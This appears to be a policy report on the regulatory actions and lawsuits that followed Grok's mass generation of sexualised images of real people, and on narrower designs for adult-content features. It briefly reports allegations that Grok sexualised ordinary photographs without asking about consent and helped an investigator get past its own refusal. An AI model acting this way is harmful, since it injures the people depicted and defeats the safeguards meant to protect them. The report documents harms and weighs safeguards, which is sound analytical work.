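Regulators have secured changes to Grok but have made few formal findings. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked it in January, and the Philippines followed. AFP reported that the Philippines lifted its ban within days, after xAI agreed to remove Grok's ability to create pornographic content there.

Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened an investigation into X on January 12. In an October update, Ofcom (2026) said it had gathered its evidence and would now decide whether X had complied with its duties to protect people from illegal content. If Ofcom has reasonable grounds to think X failed, it will issue a provisional view, and X can respond before any final decision.

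Ofcom couldn't investigate image creation in the standalone Grok service because the Online Safety Act doesn't fully cover chatbots. The company still agreed to restrict the service. In January it blocked people from using standalone Grok to make or view images of real people in revealing clothes. It later stopped anyone with a British internet address from using standalone Grok to generate, view or share pornographic images, and barred its companion chatbots, including Ani, from sexually explicit conversations with British users.

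xAI has in effect withdrawn its adult mode from Britain in both media, without any finding that it broke the law. Ofcom describes the second round of restrictions as protecting children from pornography, a reason that applies to text as well as images. The investigation also found that users who hadn't verified their age could sometimes see pornography on X, a gap in its age checks that X has since closed.

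On January 8, the European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok until the end of 2026, and later that month it opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act. Vergnolle treated the case as unresolved in early December. The Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their features create. AI Forensics found that X acknowledged generative AI as a significant risk in its risk reports but didn't mention Grok by name. The group also warned that the Act didn't cover Grok's own app and website, so a company could satisfy the regulator by moving the same capability there.

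Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which oversees X's use of personal data in the EU, opened its own inquiry in February. No outcome is known.

In the United States, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in mid-January. Two days later he demanded that xAI stop creating and distributing such images, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). His investigation has no known result either. A group of 35 attorneys general also wrote to the company, demanding among other things that every X user be able to control whether Grok can edit what they post, according to the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*. This would have given the people in the photographs some say.

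### The lawsuits

More than a dozen people have sued over sexual images of themselves that they say Grok generated, including some that show them as minors, according to The Straits Times' *Virginia, Oregon sue Musk’s SpaceX over Grok AI’s creation of child sexual*. Teenagers from Tennessee filed one of these suits in March 2026. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued in January. Her lawyer calls xAI "a public nuisance and a not reasonably safe product", KION reported. xAI countersued, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring any dispute in Tarrant County, Texas.

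No court has yet decided whether the company is liable for the pictures. In September the judge in the California class action refused to transfer it to Texas or put it on hold. Jess Asato's claim in London also continues.

The City of Baltimore was the first American government body among these plaintiffs. Its March *Complaint* (2026) seeks penalties and an injunction under the city's consumer protection law. On November 23, Virginia and Oregon announced the first suits by states. Both accuse the company of misleading consumers about Grok's safety while promoting a mode that could turn an ordinary photograph into a nude.

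FOX 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026) describes Virginia's complaint, which alleges that Musk personally pressed employees to loosen restrictions on Grok Imagine in 2025 because xAI was behind its competitors. The complaint also alleges that the safety team had only two or three people before the launch, and that X laid off about half of its trust-and-safety engineers that November. When X limited image editing to subscribers in January, its revenue from purchases in the mobile app allegedly rose 18% in one day.

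Between September and December 2025, xAI sent more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Virginia alleges that police initially couldn't use more than 90% of them because xAI had left out basic information about users and their locations. If that is true, a company can formally meet its duty to report while doing little to help find offenders.

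State investigators also tested Grok shortly before the suit. According to the complaint, it still sexualised ordinary photographs of real people without asking about consent, and in one case it helped an investigator get past a refusal. The company disputes the overall account, and none of these claims has gone to trial.

Under consumer protection law, the states may not need to show that xAI is responsible for any particular picture, only that promises such as "zero tolerance" for child exploitation and non-consensual nudity misled people who signed up. Virginia seeks up to $2,500 for each wilful violation, as well as the profits from the alleged misconduct. A win would give other companies reason to be careful about what they promise, but it wouldn't necessarily settle whether an explicit mode is itself an unsafe product.

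In July the company also sued Minnesota's attorney general to block a new state law on AI tools that carries penalties of up to $500,000 for each unlawful use, Gantert reported.

### What caused the damage

The explicit mode had existed for nearly five months when the flood of pictures began on X, so it can't have caused the flood by itself. Private abuse may have been common during those months without anyone outside the company noticing. But the sudden increase at the end of December came after X had made photographs easier to edit and Musk had drawn attention to the feature.

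Most of the pictures on X also weren't the kind an explicit mode is meant to produce. Many showed women in bikinis or underwear, and the image editor of a company with no adult mode could have made nearly all of those if the company didn't treat them as sexual. To that extent, what happened in January 2026 is evidence about image editors in general, and a company that refuses all nudity could have the same problem.

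Photo editing did more than Spicy mode to determine who got hurt, because it exposed anyone whose picture was online. Open access to editing became so harmful because Grok carried out requests that ChatGPT and Gemini, which can also edit uploaded photos, refused in the Reuters test.

Public posting probably accounts for much of the scale. Anyone who saw one altered picture could ask for another in the next reply, and the result appeared under the woman's own post, where her followers would see it. The *Times* compared Grok's output with that of Mr. Deepfakes, once among the largest forums for fake sexual images, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. In nine days, Grok's account posted over 40 times as many sexualised images of women as the forum had videos, though the comparison isn't exact because videos take more work than single images.

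Public posting alone wasn't enough to cause the problem either. The account kept posting pictures publicly after mid-January, yet the share showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10%. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, argues that non-consensual AI images on X go well beyond Grok, which suggests that the platform would have had a smaller version of this problem anyway.

The explicit mode seems to have mainly affected how severe the pictures were. AI Forensics found pictures of nudity and sexual acts in Grok's own service, where most victims would never come across them. These pictures matter most to a company deciding whether to allow explicit images, but nobody has been able to count them. They show that combining an explicit mode with real people's photographs produces serious abuse, though nobody can tell from them how much abuse there would have been if xAI had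 allowed explicit pictures only of invented adults.

xAI's permissive approach may lie behind all of this. If Virginia's allegations are right, the same pressure to attract users produced the Spicy preset, the loose rules on editing and the small safety team. A more cautious company might then get better results from the same features, though it would have to show how.

There is no comparable case for text. OpenAI never released its erotica, and no other company has offered an erotic text mode to an audience like X's. The closest episode was in July 2025, when Grok's account posted violent sexual fantasies about Will Stancil, a Minnesota lawyer and commentator, at other users' request. Stancil hadn't consented, and the posts were as public as the later pictures, so text can do this kind of harm. Nothing like the January wave followed, but xAI also quickly restricted the account that week,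 after it had posted praise of Hitler. Nobody has published a count of problems in the sexual chats offered by Grok's companions.

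## Narrower ways to unlock adult images

xAI put photorealistic nudity, real people's faces and photo uploads into one product, and on X it added public posting. A company can leave out any of these, and most of xAI's competitors leave out nearly all of them. Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* allow only "safe for work" pictures and apply even to images a user has kept private or deleted. Adobe (2026) bans pornographic material and explicit nudity from its generative features. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* rule out erotic content in writing as well as pictures, with some room for art, education and science.

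Between xAI's approach and these bans are at least seven narrower designs, and a company can combine them.

### Text only

OpenAI planned a text-only mode. Such a mode can't produce a nude picture of somebody's classmate or a photorealistic image of child abuse. It still carries the risks of erotic chat, including dependence and stories about minors, and it offers nothing to adults who want pictures.

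The company also still has to check uploaded images if the chatbot accepts them. OpenAI has found users uploading CSAM and asking ChatGPT to describe it in detail, or using it in sexual role-play.

Some of the risk comes from features that erotica doesn't need. Common Sense Media (2026) found that Grok's companions rewarded regular use with special clothing and sent notifications to continue sexual scenes. In long conversations, even companions built for teenagers began replying with explicit content.

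### Drawn or stylised pictures only

Fansly, a subscription site for adult creators, banned photorealistic AI content in June 2025, according to Sacra's *AI OnlyFans at $100M/year* (2026). A rule like this prevents most of the harm that depends on viewers mistaking a picture for a photograph. The woman whose manager believed a fake OnlyFans page was hers would have had less to explain if the pictures had been cartoons, though a recognisable cartoon can still humiliate someone.

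Sexual drawings of minors can also be illegal, as in the Canadian and Australian cases, and age is harder to judge in a drawing because many styles give adult characters large eyes and small noses. NIST's error rates come from photographs, so they are a poor guide to how well software would judge a cartoon character's age.

People who like illustrated erotica lose almost nothing under this design, though payment companies may object to some of the illustrations. 404 Media's *Massive Creator Platform Fansly Bans Furries* reports that Fansly banned much of its content about human-like animals and blamed its payment processors, which classed that content as simulated bestiality. Futurism noted that the ban included hand-drawn work.

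### Invented adults, without uploads or names

This design comes closest to giving adults what they can reasonably ask for. Grok's rules have partly matched it since January 2026. The Tatva reported Musk as saying that, with adult settings on, Grok can show limited nudity of imaginary adults, as in an R-rated film. In August, SpaceXSI (2026), the renamed xAI, put into force a policy that forbids undressing real people, pornographic likenesses and sexualising children, but doesn't forbid sexual pictures of invented adults.

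But Grok still accepts photographs, and Virginia's investigators say it was still sexualising them in November. An adult mode that doesn't accept uploads would be a much stronger safeguard than telling users what they may not do with them.

xAI may have tried something closer to that in 2025. PiunikaWeb (2025) collected complaints from users that Grok had stopped making explicit videos from uploaded pictures in the second half of October, and that it now rejected even cartoon nudity. These are only users' posts, and they don't show how long the restrictions lasted. If they are accurate, the change did little for people photographed on X, where the flood of edited pictures began two months later.

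A generator that accepts no uploads or names can still draw a face that resembles a real person. The *Usage Policy* (2026) of Black Forest Labs, the German company behind the FLUX image models, warns customers that an output may not be unique. Blocking uploads and names also excludes consenting couples who want pictures of themselves.

Apparent age remains the worst problem. Fanvue, a subscription site that accepts AI-generated performers, sensibly bars any who resemble minors, even if a caption or prompt gives an adult age. Its *Community Guidelines* (2025) say at least three moderators assess the media. xAI's instructions to Grok were much looser, according to Virginia's complaint. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, an Associated Press story copied by HeadTopics, says xAI told the chatbot to "assume good intent" and not to assume that words such as "teenage" or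 "girl" meant a minor.

Fanvue's method would be hard to apply to a popular generator. If three people each spent ten seconds on every picture, three million pictures would take them a combined 25,000 hours.

### Nudity without sexual acts

Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) bans content relating to sexual acts, along with non-consensual intimate imagery, but doesn't mention plain nudity. Adobe similarly lets customers share stored files containing nudity behind a mature-content warning, but requires them to keep explicit sexual content in private storage.

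This design suits painters, photographers and medical illustrators. It excludes most pornography, including the extreme scenes that OpenAI's engineers struggled to keep out of text. But even a plain nude harms someone depicted without her consent, so the design protects other people only if the company also keeps real people out of these images.

Policies often allow nudity according to its purpose, which a filter can't detect. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids, for example, content made for "sexual gratification", but the same nude could be a figure study or pornography. Google's advertising rules give more concrete examples. They allow nudity in classical art and partial nudity in a guide to breast self-examination, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands & Clarifies Sexual Content Advertising Policy*.

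### Performers who license their own likeness

Adult platforms have the most experience with this design, although they mostly check finished pictures uploaded by known account holders. OnlyFans accepts AI content only if it clearly features the verified creator and is labeled, according to Passionfruit's *The Ins and Outs of Using AI on Onlyfans Without Being Banned*. iWantEmpire's *AI-Generated and Animated Content* (2025) requires such content to resemble the account's owner or a verified performer, and nobody else. Fanvue checks creators' identity documents and has them appear live on camera, according to its *Content Moderation & Protection Policy*.

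An image generator could use the same checks. A performer would prove who she is, license her likeness, and let subscribers make pictures of her. No other design gives the company real evidence of consent, but this one would serve few people and require performers to hand over identity documents.

A woman's signature is also limited evidence of consent, since someone may have pressured her to sign. A woman who agrees to nude pictures hasn't necessarily agreed to every scene a subscriber can think of. Black Forest Labs requires its European customers to get consent to the particular "generation or manipulation", so one signature may not be enough.

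She may also change her mind. The company can then delete her likeness and stop making pictures, but it can't recall the ones subscribers have saved. Her contract may also make it harder to withdraw. Terms.Law's *OnlyFans Terms of Service* says creators grant OnlyFans a broad licence to their content that continues after their accounts are deleted. A generator's operator with a similar licence might claim the right to keep producing new scenes of someone who had left.

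### Private output with no one-step posting

OnlyFans told Ofcom that all its sexually explicit pictures and videos are behind a paywall, so nobody comes across them by accident. A generator can similarly show a picture only to the user who asked for it, with no public link and no button for posting it. On X, this would have stopped each altered photograph from prompting the next request.

Keeping adult images private barely inconveniences legitimate users, so there is little reason not to do it. But a user can still save a picture and send it to anyone. Privacy also hides abuse from bystanders who might have reported it, and the most explicit pictures AI Forensics found came from outside X.

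### A separate model trained without images of children

A company could keep sexual content out of its general image model and train a second model, for adult users only, without images of children. The general model could then keep its strict filters and still draw ordinary family scenes. The company would pay for two models, but users of the adult model would lose little from the exclusion of children.

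The second model could still depict real adults, and Creţu's results suggest that it could also draw some children, mostly teenagers. None of the companies discussed here has described releasing such a model.

Black Forest Labs instead filters nude and pornographic pictures out of its training data. The company's *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) reports that further training before release then cut successful attempts to produce abusive images by 77% to 98%. The testing firm Cinder used about 3,800 prompts, and people judged the results. OpenAI says American law forbids this kind of testing, and Black Forest Labs doesn't explain how its testing fits with laws like that. These are also a company's figures for its own product, and a model that has to draw sex well might not improve nearly as much.

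### What to measure after release

Each design has a characteristic failure that an operator can look for.

| Design | Likely failure | How the operator would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | A long role-play drifts towards a minor, or a user becomes dependent | Reviews of whole conversations; long daily sessions |
| Drawn images | A character looks under 18 | Reviewers judge a sample by appearance, without seeing the stated age |
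| Invented adults | A face matches a real person | She reports it, or a check against known faces finds it |
| Nudity only | The nude shows a real person, or the scene is sexual | Reports, and samples of pictures the filter passed |
| Licensed performers | The product makes pictures after consent ends | The log shows any picture dated after the withdrawal |
| Private output | Copies appear elsewhere | Other platforms and victims send reports |
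| Separate model | The model can draw children | Testers ask for ordinary, clothed children and get them |

Reports from the people depicted matter most, because they can identify a likeness that no filter would recognise. The operator should make reporting easy for someone who has never used the product. xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026) promises reporting without an account, removal within 48 hours and notice of the outcome. Fanvue's *New Policy* (2026) adds reasonable steps to remove similar copies and prevent new uploads, and penalties for knowingly false requests. A low number of reports doesn't prove that a product is safe, though, since many victims don't know the picture exists.

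Operators should measure how long removal takes from when the image was created as well as from when someone complained, and publish the slowest cases along with the average. They also need to be able to turn the feature off quickly, because even fast removal can't keep up when images are posted in very large numbers. At the rate CCDH estimated, Grok's account would have posted about 550,000 more sexualised images in the 48 hours allowed for removing one.

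The share of outputs that a filter flags is useful mainly when it changes suddenly. A drop could mean that users are behaving better or that the filter has gotten worse, so reviewers also have to sample the pictures it let through.

If reviewers uphold most appeals against blocked pictures, the filter is probably too strict. But few people will appeal when their pornography is blocked, so the operator should also check a random sample of blocked pictures.

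### The case for allowing adult images

Adults can legally view pornography in most democracies, so a company that refuses to make it should have a better reason than distaste. Pictures of invented adults also don't require performers, so no one is underpaid or coerced on a film set to make them. However, the model may have learned from images of performers who never agreed to that use.

Broad bans also affect people who aren't after pornography. MIT Technology Review (2023) found that Midjourney blocked the words "placenta", "cervix" and "vulva" but allowed "liver" and "kidney". Midjourney's founder called the ban a stopgap. On Adobe's forum, a photographer whose classic nudes have hung in museums complains that the AI tools won't edit them (*Limitation of Adobe Generative AI user guidelines*, 2022). Another customer says he doesn't want pornography and calls the limits on human figures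 puritanical (*AI Content Restrictions*, 2025).

These are good arguments for better filters and for the nudity-only design. They give less support to allowing explicit, photorealistic pictures, since medical diagrams and most figure studies don't need to be both. The case for allowing those pictures has to rest on adults' freedom and enjoyment, which matter, but not enough to outweigh serious harm to other people.

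### What open models already supply

The strongest practical objection to refusing is that it may achieve little, because someone determined to make a fake nude doesn't need Grok. Anyone with a suitable computer can run an open-weight image model without a company's filters, and no developer can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Black Forest Labs says its founders' open models alone have been downloaded more than 400 million times.

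But most people aren't that determined. They would have to find a model, install it and learn to use it, whereas on X they only had to reply to a post. A mainstream product also already has a very large audience. In its complaint, Virginia counts about 6.4 million X accounts in the state and 986,624 downloads of the Grok app there between January 2025 and September 2026, according to FOX 5 DC.

Open tools have also become somewhat harder to find. Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, and its competitor Tensor.Art temporarily restricted pornographic and celebrity models. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that people who make such models were running out of easy places to host them. People can still share the models elsewhere, but each extra step will discourage some people who are only curious.

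The objection can also support refusing. Adults lose little from a company's refusal if open models are a good substitute for a mainstream product. But if open models are too awkward to use to be a good substitute, the company would be giving many people an ability they didn't really have before, and some of them would abuse it. The objection is strongest for pictures of invented adults, where wider access does the least harm.

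### A worked decision

Suppose a company sells a chatbot and a tool that edits uploaded photographs in the United States, Canada, Britain and the European Union, on the web and through an iPhone app. Its managers want an adult mode for both products.

The narrower approaches first limit who can be depicted. The chatbot must refuse sexual content about real people, and it may not make sexual edits to any uploaded photograph, including edits that put people in underwear. Sexual images can therefore show only fictional adults.

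Canadian law then requires them to refuse sexual content about minors in both media, drawings included.

Their current image model draws children well, so they would need a second model for adult pictures.

Next the managers estimate what the filters would miss. Suppose adults make a million photorealistic sexual pictures a month, and one in 1,000 appears to show a minor. A detector as accurate as the best one Creţu's team tested on web images of people would miss about 76 of those 1,000 pictures and wrongly block about 133,000 of the rest. The company could accept annoying some customers, but not producing 76 sexual pictures of apparent children every month. Because it also has no lawful way to find out in advance whether the real number would be five or 500, the managers reject photorealistic images.

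For the chatbot, the main remaining question is who the user is. They require a document to verify the user's age instead of relying on age prediction, and the chatbot offers self-contained stories, not a companion.

Because of Grok's history, they release even this slowly. They keep the stories on the website, since Apple has long prohibited pornography in its App Store. In October 2026 Apple also began requiring apps that host users' content to filter non-consensual intimate imagery, according to Engadget's *Apple updates App Store rules*. That rule could affect their ordinary photo editor too, so they test the editor for bikini edits first.

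The company therefore launches written erotica and keeps sexual pictures out of the image tool, but stops blocking medical words so that people can get anatomical diagrams. If the managers later want to try adult images, they start with drawings of invented adults. A separate model makes these for a few thousand verified users, who can't upload images or create public links. The managers stop the trial if a reviewer confirms one sexual picture of a real person or an apparent minor, and don't restart it until the engineers can explain how the picture got through.
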